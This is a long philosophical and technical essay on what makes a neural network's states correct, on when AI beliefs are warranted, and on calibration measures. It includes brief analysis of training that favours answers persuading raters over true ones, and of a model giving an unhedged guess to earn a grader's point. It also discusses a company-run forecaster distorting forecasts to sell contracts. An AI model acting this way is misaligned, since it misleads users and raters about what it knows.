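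Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to neural networks too. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. They don't think it matters that genetic mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss, because in both cases an optimisation process establishes a goal and a normal way of pursuing it.

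In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a system that has only ever received text could have states about dogs or rainstorms. They set two conditions in a later summary of their argument. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think text can supply the information because people who live in the world wrote it, and people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. To meet the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model for factual accuracy preserves the states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in rule-bound domains such as board games, where tracking the position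 helps a model predict the next move. Adding a camera is not necessary, and it is not sufficient either, because a model that takes in images may learn only patterns of pixels.

A commenter on the dialogue doubts that history can explain why it is an error to mistake a cow for a horse at night. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, natural selection never penalised the brain for making this mistake. Her responses to this cow and to any particular horse are also both side effects of a state that was useful for other animals in the past. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. On this view, if a friend points out the cow's horns and she stops making the mistake, her earlier response was a malfunction. But then whether she is wrong now depends on what happens later, and a network whose weights no longer change may never face further selection.

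Selection can't separate properties that always occurred together. If the training pictures included no cows at night, the pictures that contained a horse were exactly the pictures that contained a "horse or cow at night". The same problem arises in a standard example from biology. Some philosophers say that a certain state in a frog's brain represents flies, because it helped ancestral frogs by carrying information about them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander holds that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving things. If an experimenter drags a dark pellet past the animal, it makes an error if the state represents flies, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving things.

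Individual parts of a network may not have clear functions, because training selects for the performance of the whole. Another commenter imagines a network that recognises objects perfectly although each component responds to an odd mixture, such as horses, night-time cows, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas. The combination of active components would identify the object, so calling one component a faulty horse detector would misdescribe how it works.

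### The world, or what people write about it

In the case of language models, what people write usually matches the facts. Suppose a novel appeared in 1973 but every catalogue and website dates it to 1974. A model that answers "1974" has predicted the text correctly, and any rater who looks up the date will approve the answer. Has the model made a mistake?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) accepts the teleosemantic approach but draws a different conclusion from it. It argues that the internal features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects these features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of the model's outputs. On this view, a state that matches the shared belief in 1974 is correct even though the belief is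 false. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had already raised the worry that text alone can't connect a model to the world. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages sent by cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders without ever seeing anything on land. They argue that when an islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus can't know what the words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, just as scientists infer microscopic causes from what they can observe. They admit that there is little direct evidence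 that language models form such hypotheses.

Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that training selects for tracking the world when this helps a model predict text, as it might with a physics textbook. But with the novel, the same training favours 1974 over 1973 and so moves the model away from the truth. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues more broadly that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when philosophers apply it to systems selected for adequate language.

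The method of fine-tuning affects which standard applies. A rater can reward only what she believes to be true, so her mistakes become part of what training selects for. A program that runs the model's code and checks the output rewards code that passes, whatever anyone believes about it. The states selected by this kind of training are more plausibly about how the code behaves, at least for the behavior the checks cover.

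A state that represents the world may not be a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that models represent things and ask what standard their states must meet. A woman who imagines she is the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one. If she believes it, her belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for belief. But the states of a pre-trained model are supposed to help assign the right probabilities to the next word. A false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard if it led to the right probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models as such do not generally have beliefs.

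Other models might have internal states for which truth is the standard, if developers reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, connect the model to a camera, or train it on text selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. They acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only to what raters believe, and they leave open exactly what it takes for truth to become the standard.

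Their argument also determines when contradictions count as a fault. People learn from a world without contradictions, but a pre-trained model learns from text that is full of them, so contradictory answers may be what it was trained to give. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, failing a coherence test is a fault in a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, but may not be one in a model that only predicts text.

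Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a model's credence in a claim. A researcher asks, "Is it the case that p?", and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure". Call this total A, and let D be the total for all the ways of disagreeing. The credence is then

cr(p) = A / (A + D).

For example, if the model assigns 60% to agreeing, 20% to disagreeing and 20% to other replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Researchers can calculate this number for any language model, but in a pre-trained model it is a forecast of how a text would continue. The number measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs.

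### The purposes of designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, bases the standard on the purposes for which people make and use AI systems. A thing's etiological functions come from its history, as the heart's function does on Millikan's account. The abstract replaces these with "deployment functions", which are the things people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

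It is less obvious how anyone's intentions could give functions to the parts of a network. Engineers do not write these parts by hand and often do not know what they do. As the abstract reports, Hurshman argued in 2024 that components of opaque networks therefore lack functions derived from intentions. The abstract responds with the example of Roman concrete. This concrete is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do so. In the same way, the function of a network component is whatever it does to help the system fulfil its purpose.

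This account can explain why responding to the night-time cow is an error even if training never included one. If an app is for identifying horses, and the pattern contributes by indicating horses, the pattern fails to do its job when it responds to a cow. The abstract's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit the aims of interpretability research. Researchers usually want to predict failures and improve a system for its current uses, which may differ from what training shaped its parts to do.

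However, people can change their purposes while the network stays the same. If a farmer uses the app to count large animals of any kind, responding to a cow is no longer an error. If another customer is using it at the same moment to find a lost horse, the same response is an error for her. The user's purpose is a sensible standard for judging a product, but an odd one for determining what the network itself represents. It also relies on outside interpreters, which Steve says a physical theory of representation should avoid.

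### What the system does with the state

The standard might instead come from how the system uses the state. One commenter on the dialogue rejects Millikan's approach and argues that seeing a cow as a horse is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a torch would reveal. On this view, someone who expects an even chance of brown fur or black-and-white patches has made no error, and "horse or cow at night" describes her state accurately. But if she confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, she was wrong, whatever her ancestors' history. The commenter also wants to say that people can mistake a comet for a star, even if telling them apart never helped anyone's ancestors survive.

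Researchers can apply this test to a network, such as one John imagines that removes noise from pictures. If the network turns a blurred picture of a cow into a sharp image with a mane, its later processing has treated the animal as a horse. The earlier state therefore misrepresented the cow as a horse, rather than accurately representing it as "horse or cow at night". The hand-edited Othello positions provide similar evidence, since the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

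Some systems correct themselves, which gives them a standard of their own. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues that such mechanisms work to keep a system directed at the same thing, and that this determines when the system counts as broken or fooled, even if no designer explicitly intended it. For example, a camera that follows a car might search for it again after a lorry blocks the view, and turn back if it has locked on to a similar car. Following the wrong car is then an error by the standard built into how the camera works.

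But predictions have content too, so the same problem can arise for them. The network that draws a mane may be predicting a horse, or it may be predicting "a horse, or a cow drawn as a horse". An observer has better grounds for choosing between such descriptions when the system compares its prediction with a later input and adjusts its behavior. A model that only predicts text can compare its predictions only with more text. If it predicts that a sentence will end with "the earth is flat", and the sentence does, the model has no sign that anything is wrong. A coding agent can also check its work by running the program it has just repaired. If a test fails, the agent can be wrong by its own standard about having removed the bug.

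A system that never checks its predictions can therefore easily meet a standard based on its own use, since it could be badly deluded without registering an error. An observer has to decide what the system is trying to do, and can't infer this from behaviour without normative assumptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly alien. A state might track a category that is useful for prediction but doesn't correspond to any human concept.

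Even so, an evaluator who wants to predict what a system will do next should look first at how it uses its states. Its next step depends on the network as it is now, and training matters only through its effects on that network. Someone deciding whether to sell the horse app has more reason to care about its intended purpose, because customers will rely on it to find horses regardless of how the network uses the pattern.

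### Reliable processes and proper functions

Once we know what a belief is about, we can check whether it is true, but not yet whether it is warranted. One standard for warrant is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in a simple form in 1979. As Graham (2023) explains in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, this form counts a belief as justified only if it comes from a process that is reliable in the circumstances where the believer forms it. Evaluators can apply this standard fairly easily by asking a model many similar questions and counting how often it is right.

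Reliability can be accidental, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes Alvin Plantinga's case of Sam, whose brain lesion causes mostly false beliefs but also makes him believe that he has a lesion. The process behind that one belief always gives a true result, but Sam doesn't know that he has a lesion, because he would believe it without any evidence. Justified beliefs can also come from unreliable processes. In Graham's example, aliens kidnap a woman and connect her to a computer that feeds her false experiences. Her beliefs about her surroundings are mostly false, although she forms them as sensibly as ever. When developers deceive a model, the same question arises of whether beliefs formed sensibly from false inputs are justified.

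Plantinga concludes that warrant requires proper function. To a first approximation, he holds that a belief is warranted if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Properly functioning cognitive faculties produced the belief.
2. Those faculties aim at producing true beliefs.
3. Their design plan is a good one, so beliefs formed in this way, in the right environment, are very likely to be true.
4. The believer is in the kind of environment for which the faculties were designed.

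A design plan specifies how something should respond in each circumstance and for what purpose. It need not come from a conscious designer, since some philosophers use evolution to explain how faculties can have a design plan.

Plantinga asks what turns a true belief into knowledge. Michael Bergmann asks only what makes a belief justified, so he drops the fourth condition and adds that the believer must not think that something has undermined the belief. On his account, the kidnapped woman's beliefs are justified. Graham makes a related distinction between working normally and fulfilling a function. A car on a garage lift may be in perfect order, although it can't take anyone anywhere. Similarly, a model might correctly learn the name of a country's president and give the same name after an election it has no information about. Its answer could still be justified on Bergmann's account if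 it meets his other conditions, but it would not be warranted on Plantinga's.

If a system's functions come from design or selection, two identical systems can differ in whether their beliefs are warranted. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact duplicate of him. This "Swampman" has no designer and no evolutionary history, but many philosophers think he could still have warranted beliefs. The same problem arises for AI, since a random number generator could in principle produce the exact weights of a trained chatbot. The copy would answer every question as the chatbot does, but it would have no functions from training. Graham argues that other accounts of where functions come from can avoid this problem.

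### Whether training aims at truth

Plantinga's second condition is the hardest for language models to meet. Next-word prediction does not meet it directly. After the words "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of", the best prediction is "bad luck", and training strengthens whatever leads the model to predict it.

A defender could extend Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with natural selection and reply that parts of a system can aim at truth even if the whole does not. If training selected part of a model for representing physics accurately, accurate representation might be that part's function. This reply works only for subjects on which most text is accurate. Training selects the false answer about the mirror and about the novel that every catalogue misdates. Prediction might therefore give a model warranted beliefs on some subjects and not on others.

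Approval-based reward comes closer to meeting the condition when raters check the facts. If a rater can't check a date, she may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and training then favours whatever persuades her. Even if raters caught every error, it would be uncertain whether the model aimed at approval or truth, because the two would always coincide during training, just as horses coincided with "horses or cows at night". They would differ only on questions the raters couldn't check. An automatic grader with an accurate answer key ties the reward more closely to truth, but it may still give no credit for admitting doubt, as in the case of the obscure book.

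Suppose a model gives accurate medical advice only because the text it learned from happened to be accurate. Reliabilists can count its beliefs as warranted because its answers are mostly true, but on Plantinga's account they resemble Sam's belief about his lesion. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants correct advice today, but it matters more if she plans to ask untested questions. If training selected for accuracy, she has some reason to expect accurate answers there too, whereas if it selected for approval, she should expect them mainly where raters could spot mistakes.

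### Problems with a norm of truth

So far, truth has seemed a suitable aim for beliefs, even if training often fails to provide it. *Against the Truth Norm* challenges the principle that a believer ought to believe all and only truths. Its objection concerns beliefs about one's own beliefs, and applies even to ideal believers with unlimited minds.

Suppose a novel appeared in 1973 and a model does not believe that it did. A norm that requires the model to believe every truth then requires it to believe both that the novel appeared in 1973 and that the model doesn't believe this. But once the model believes the first claim, the second becomes false, so following the norm gives it a false belief.

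The norm still fails if it is revised to say that a believer ought to believe what it would believe in an ideal situation where it knew everything. In that situation it would correctly believe that it was omniscient, so it ought to believe this now, although it is false. The revised norm also fails to require belief in ordinary facts, such as that there are cats, because an omniscient believer could exist in a world without them. *Against the Truth Norm* also rejects further interpretations.

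A language model's beliefs about its own knowledge matter because developers train it to describe what it knows. If developers teach a model to say that it doesn't know when a novel was published, and later teach it the date, that statement becomes false. An evaluator should therefore check such statements against what the model knows when it makes them.

An evaluator can still check a date against a reliable catalogue, and the argument doesn't undermine norms that depend on a believer's evidence. A model that has seen only scraps of text about an author may be right to give 1974 a credence of 20%, even if a perfectly accurate believer would give it 0% or 100%. Hofweber and colleagues' claim that a false belief is defective is easier to defend than the full truth norm, because it applies to one belief at a time and doesn't require a model to believe every truth.

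### Verdicts on the obscure book

In the original case of the obscure novel, the model answered "1974" without hedging, although its credence in that answer was only 20%. Its training had given no credit for admitting ignorance. If the 20% credence is calibrated, the standards disagree less about the credence than about the unhedged answer.

| Standard | The 20% credence in 1974 | The unhedged answer "1974" |
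|---|---|---|
| Truth | More accurate if the novel appeared in 1974 than if it did not | Right if the novel appeared in 1974 and wrong otherwise |
| Training history, if it ties the model to the world | No fault if training selected the underlying process for tracking dates | Wrong if the date is wrong, but omitting the doubt is no fault because the reward ignored it |
| Training history, if it ties the model to text and human beliefs | No fault if it fits what people have written about the novel | Right if it matches the accepted date, even if that date is false |
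| Intended purpose | No fault, and a good reason to warn the user | A failure if the date is wrong, because the user also got no warning; if it is right, she was lucky |
| The system's own use, if its goal is to earn the grader's point | No fault | No fault, because guessing was its only chance of a point |
| The system's own use, if its goal is to inform the user | No fault | A fault in what it said, because the answer conveys more confidence than the model has |
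| Process reliabilism | Warranted, if a reliable process for credences is one that produces calibrated ones | An outright belief in 1974 would be unwarranted, because four in five such guesses are wrong |
| Proper functionalism | Warranted only if the process that produced it also aims at accuracy and is working properly | An outright belief in 1974 would be unwarranted, because a good design plan makes true beliefs very likely |

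## Measuring what a miscalibrated belief costs under a given objective

The verdicts on the obscure novel assumed that the model's 20% credence was calibrated. Suppose instead that only one in ten of its guesses at that confidence is right. The credence is then too high, but the error makes no difference to a librarian who looks up every date the model is less than 50% sure of. It matters to a librarian who looks up only dates with less than a 15% chance of being right, because she will trust this one when she shouldn't. The oldest ways of scoring forecasts ignore such differences between users, while newer measures are based on what users do with the forecasts.

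### Scores that favour honest reports

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number, which we can treat as a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared distance between the report and the outcome. If p is the reported probability, and x is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, the penalty is

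(x − p)².

A forecaster whose credence is q but who reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Differentiating with respect to p gives −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her credence, p = q.

The penalty under the logarithmic score is −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its derivative is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the best report is again p = q.

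Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, without squaring. A forecaster with credence q who reports p then expects a penalty of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p. If her credence is 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting it honestly, but only 0.4 for claiming to be certain the event will occur.

The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event occurs after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If she gave it a 0.01% chance, the Brier penalty barely changes, because it cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, point out that there are infinitely many proper scoring rules and no clear way to choose among them. The choice also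 matters to developers who use such scores as training rewards.

### Calibration error and the base rate

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. An evaluator groups the forecasts by their stated probability, finds how far each group's probability is from the share of its events that occurred, and averages these gaps over all forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_p / T) × |p − f_p|.

Here T is the number of forecasts, n_p is the number that gave probability p, and f_p is the share of those events that occurred. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says 40% half the time and 60% the other half. The events occur 20% of the time after a 40% forecast and 80% of the time after a 60% forecast. Both probabilities are off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

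A model can have an ECE of zero without telling any two cases apart. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) gives an example in which half of all cases have a 30% chance of ending in some event and the other half have a 90% chance. If the cases are shipments that may arrive late, the base rate, or overall frequency, of lateness is 60%. A model that predicts 30% for the first kind of shipment and 90% for the second has an ECE of zero, but so does a model that predicts 60% for every shipment. The model that always predicts the base rate can't help a customer choose which shipments to insure.

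The Brier score does distinguish the two models. If a forecaster says p and the event occurs with frequency f, her average penalty is

f(1 − f) + (p − f)².

The first term is smallest when f is near 0 or 1, so a forecaster can lower it by sorting cases into groups with very different frequencies. The second term is the squared calibration error, which is zero for both models. Their average penalties still differ: 0.24 for the model that always predicts 60%, and 0.15 for the model that separates the shipments.

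### What saying 70% costs

Suppose a third model says 70% for every shipment, although only 60% are late. For each shipment, a customer can buy a contract that costs t points and pays one point if the shipment is late. Buying gains her 1 − t points if it is late and loses her t points if it is on time, and not buying leaves her with zero. If a share q of the shipments are late, buying gains her an average of

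q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t.

She should therefore buy whenever the probability of lateness exceeds the price.

At a price of 0.5, the customer buys. She would also have bought on a correct forecast of 60%, so the error costs her nothing. At a price of 0.65, she buys because the forecast of 0.7 is higher than the price, and she loses an average of 0.05 points per shipment. With a forecast of 60% she would not have bought, so the error accounts for the whole loss. As the price approaches 0.7 from below, the cost of the error approaches 0.1. Above 0.7 she declines to buy, and the cost returns to zero. The forecast is off by ten percentage points at every price, but the error costs her something only at prices between 0.6 and 0.7.

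Proper scoring rules are averages of such costs over many prices. If all prices between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average cost of saying 70% when 60% is warranted is the integral of t − 0.6 from 0.6 to 0.7, which is 0.005. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 70% and 0.24 for one of 60%, so the error adds 0.01, twice the average cost. The factor of two comes from the derivative 2(p − q). The logarithmic score also averages over prices, but its derivative shows that it weights each price by 1/(t(1 − t)). That weight is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 101 at a price of 0.99, so the logarithmic score gives far more weight to decisions that depend on whether something is almost certain.

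Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions matter, and a forecaster who does well on average can still do badly for a particular user. Kleinberg and colleagues consider events that occur half the time and a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right in 80% of cases. Her average Brier penalty is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Suppose a user must bet on every event. Betting that it will occur wins 0.9 points or loses 0.1, while betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. If the user hears 50% every time, he always bets that the event will occur and gains 0.4 points on average. If he trusts the forecaster with the better Brier score, he gains only 0.3, because whenever she wrongly says 0%, he bets against the event and loses 0.9 points. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded scoring rule avoids this problem for every possible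 user.

### Regret for one user and for all users

Swap regret measures miscalibration for a particular decision task as the average payoff a user loses by acting on the forecasts as stated instead of first correcting each one to its true frequency. In the shipping example, the customer's swap regret is zero when the price is 0.5, and 0.05 when the price is 0.65.

Some researchers define swap regret by letting the user revise her actions instead of the forecasts, which can give a smaller figure. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of delay for half of the shipments, of which 60% are late, and an 80% chance for the other half, of which 90% are late. At a price of 0.65, the customer buys every contract. If she could revise only her actions, her one alternative would be to replace "buy" with "don't buy" throughout, which would gain her nothing because her purchases are profitable overall.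 If she could correct each forecast separately, she would stop buying after a forecast of 70% and gain an average of 0.025 points per shipment.

External regret is a weaker comparison that measures how much better the user would have done if she had heard the base rate every time. Kleinberg and colleagues introduced U-calibration error, the largest external regret over all decision tasks whose payoffs stay within a fixed range. If this error is low, no user with payoffs in that range does much worse by trusting the forecasts than by assuming the base rate.

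Forecasts can meet this guarantee and still be badly miscalibrated. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 75% for events that always occur and 25% for equally common events that never do. Suppose a user can either bet on the result, winning one point if she is right, or take 0.76 points for certain. A bet seems to be worth 0.75 points, so she takes the certain 0.76 every time. She would do the same if she heard the base rate, 50%, every time, so her external regret is zero. But if she corrected 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%, she would win one point every time, so her swap regret is 0.24. Hu and Wu show that the forecaster's U-calibration error is zero, so no bounded task would reveal a problem if the forecasts were compared with the base rate.

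Hu and Wu's own measure, Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), is the largest swap regret over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit on payoffs is necessary because raising the stakes raises the regret. The CDL of the model that predicts 70% is more than 0.1 because the limit leaves room to raise the stakes. When the contract costs just under 0.7, buying and not buying differ by almost 0.7 points if the shipment is on time, and by about 0.3 points if it is late. The stakes can grow by a factor of 1/0.7 before either difference exceeds one point, which raises the regret to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143.

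The table compares the forecasters on all four measures, using average penalties and regrets and payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | U-calibration error | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% every time; 60% of events occur | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Says 60% every time; 60% of events occur | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says 30% or 90%, correctly | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says 25% for events that never occur and 75% for events that always do | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

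The last forecaster has the best Brier score and the worst ECE and CDL. Her forecasts are the most informative of the four, but only for someone who has learned to correct them.

Decision calibration applies to a chosen class of users instead of all possible ones. Feng and Tang attribute it to 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues and describe it as requiring that these users be unable to distinguish the predicted probabilities from the true ones. This can be stricter than requiring that they lose nothing. The customer who pays 0.5 for a contract makes the right decision when the model predicts 70%, but she expects to gain 0.2 points per shipment and gains only 0.1, so she could detect the error from her accounts. Customers who face prices above 0.7 never buy, so they would have no payoffs from which to detect it.

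### Calibration and swap regret

Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no decision-maker who trusts them has any swap regret. If every forecast matches the true frequency, the action that looks best given the forecast is best on average, and correcting the forecasts changes nothing. If some forecast doesn't match, some possible user loses by trusting it. For example, if the model forecasts 70% and the true frequency is 60%, a user offered a contract for 65 cents that pays $1 if the event happens will buy it and lose 5 cents on average. Other mismatches cause losses in the same way.

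The theorem is about perfect calibration, and real forecasters always have some error. Hu and Wu show how far ECE can then differ from the worst cost to a user:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

A small ECE therefore guarantees a small loss for every user, but the ECE can be much larger than that loss. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced probabilities equally often, and each is one percentage point too high, so her ECE is 0.01. A customer facing a particular price makes a mistake only when the price falls between a forecast and its true frequency, which happens for at most one or two of the 100 forecasts. The CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008 by Hu and Wu's bounds.

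The opposite case is a forecaster who always makes the same mistake. If an event is certain and she says 99% every time, a single well-chosen price turns the error into a loss every time, and the CDL is of the same order as the ECE. An evaluator who knows only that a model's ECE is 0.01 can't tell whether the user most harmed by its errors loses about a hundredth of a point per decision or much less than a thousandth.

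### Estimating the cost from limited data

An evaluator has to estimate the true frequencies from past cases. This is hard when a model rarely outputs the same probability twice. If it outputs 70.13% only once, the observed frequency for that forecast is either 0% or 100%, so the forecast appears far off even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

More data doesn't solve this problem. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. The user names a number, and her payoff is one minus the squared distance between that number and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. In any finite sample, each forecast almost certainly appears only once, so in hindsight the user could have replaced each with the outcome that followed it. Every forecast is at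 least one third away from its outcome, so her apparent swap regret is at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though her true swap regret is zero.

Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can both limit the swap regret of every user who acts on the exact forecasts and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that smooth calibration measures, which treat nearly identical forecasts alike, can mislead users. In its example, a forecaster says 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make her perfectly calibrated, so a smooth measure puts her error close to zero. But a user who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day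 and leave it at home on every wet one.

Hartline and colleagues repair such forecasts by adding random noise, which makes 49.99% and 50.01% hard to tell apart. If the original forecasts are within an average distance ε of calibrated ones, their method reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. They prove that no method of adjusting each forecast afterwards can guarantee a better rate. Even a distance of 0.0001 therefore allows a loss on the order of 0.01.

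Another approach is to consider only corrections that keep forecasts in the same order. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a measure that does this, the cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues proposed in 2025. This restriction lets an evaluator estimate the measure from T cases with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. But the measure can't fully account for the umbrella example, where the right correction is to reverse the forecasts.

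Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how the user responds. If she rounds each forecast before acting on it, many cases share the same rounded value, and the evaluator can estimate how often the event occurs in each group. The rounding must be coarse enough to leave sufficient cases in each group, but coarser rounding discards more information. With T cases, earlier measures that group forecasts this way could achieve an estimation error of about T^(−1/3). The new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), reaches about T^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no measure that protects all users in this way can do substantially better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, which can matter in practice, an error of 0.01 would require about a million cases at the earlier rate and ten thousand at the new one.

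The improvement comes from Hu and Wu's observation that only errors near a user's own threshold affect her. SCDL measures the worst loss after rounding, with the rounding step set so that this loss roughly balances the rounding error. For example, if an evaluator finds an SCDL of 0.05, the user should round forecasts to multiples of 1/32. A forecast of 70% lies between 22/32 and 23/32, and she picks the lower value with probability 0.6 and the higher with 0.4, so that the average stays at 70%. Her swap regret is then at most four times the SCDL, or 0.2. This guarantee is loose when payoffs range only from 0 to 1, but it holds for every task with payoffs in that range.

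In most of the experimental settings, SCDL varied less from sample to sample than the other measures. It also continued to track swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, whereas the cutoff calibration error did not.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has had nothing to gain from the user's decision. Suppose instead that the company selling the contracts also runs the model that forecasts late shipments, and earns a commission on every sale. At a price of 0.65, a forecast of 70% leads the customer to buy and lose 0.05 points per shipment, so the error is a fault by the customer's objective, but it serves the company's objective because it produces a sale.

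Feng and Tang study what such a forecaster would do if she had to keep her ECE below a fixed limit. The forecaster knows the true probability in each case. The user sees only the forecast and trusts it because he knows she is keeping to the limit.

Even a limit of zero leaves the company considerable room to shape its forecasts to sell more contracts. Take 14 shipments, seven with a 30% chance of being late and seven with a 90% chance, and suppose the customer buys whenever the forecast is at least the price. If the company reports both probabilities honestly, she buys seven contracts and gains an average of 0.25 points on each. But it could forecast 65% for all seven of the risky shipments and five of the safer ones. On average, 7.8 of these 12 shipments will be late, or exactly 65%. If it forecasts 30% for the remaining two, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet it sells 12 contracts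 instead of seven and the customer only breaks even.

The customer has no swap regret in this case, because the event happens 65% of the time when the forecast is 65%. She has lost her whole gain because the company withheld information, which isn't an error under a calibration measure.

If the limit on ECE is 0.05, the company can forecast a 65% chance of delay for all 14 shipments, of which 60% will be late on average. It then sells every contract, and the customer loses an average of 0.05 points on each. Her average loss, compared with buying nothing, can't exceed the ECE, because she buys only when the forecast is at least as high as the price and so can overpay by no more than the forecast overstates the risk. Without a limit, the company could forecast 96% for every shipment and sell her the contracts at 0.95, and she would lose an average of 0.35 points on each.

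Feng and Tang work out the best distortion when the forecaster's payoff depends only on the forecast and the resulting action, not on the type of case. In general, she overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and stays perfectly calibrated in between. The company selling contracts benefits only from high forecasts, so it has no reason to understate anything. A company that also sold a premium service to customers confident that their goods would arrive on time might push low forecasts even lower. At the optimum, a little more permitted error would raise the forecaster's payoff by the same amount at either end of the scale. Otherwise, she could do better by moving some of the error from one end to the other.

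They note that neural networks' forecasts are often similarly too extreme at both ends, and suggest that their result may explain this if we treat the loss function as the forecaster's payoff. This explanation is doubtful for networks trained with a proper scoring rule, because such a rule penalises these distortions on average.

A looser limit on miscalibration can help the user. Feng and Tang construct a case in which he does better when the forecaster may be slightly miscalibrated than when she must be perfectly calibrated. Loosening the limit changes which information she finds worthwhile to reveal, and he can gain more from some of the additional information than he loses from the distortion. But if the limit is too loose, he may stop trusting the forecasts, in which case the model no longer describes his behavior.

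### Outcomes, payoffs and single beliefs

All of these measures require outcomes that the evaluator can check. An evaluator can check a delivery forecast once the shipment arrives, but if every catalogue misdates a novel, an evaluator who relies on catalogues will measure only agreement with them. Nobody can score a forecast about whether a bridge would have collapsed if its builders had chosen a cheaper design. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a warning about a late delivery prompts the carrier to hurry.

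Swap regret also requires a payoff, and people who ask a chatbot for a probability rarely say what they will do with it. U-calibration and CDL avoid this by using the worst possible task, which may be one nobody faces. The CDL of 0.143 in the shipping example applies to a customer who can buy at just under 0.7, and matters little if every contract costs 0.5. The loss that a given score allows also grows with the stakes. A CDL of 0.01 allows an average loss of up to 10 points per decision for someone whose payoffs range over 1,000 points.

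An evaluator who has both the outcomes and the payoffs can score a set of forecasts, but the score doesn't establish whether any one forecast is warranted. A report that a storm has closed the port might give a model excellent reason to forecast a 70% chance that a particular shipment will be late, even though its 70% forecasts are too high overall.

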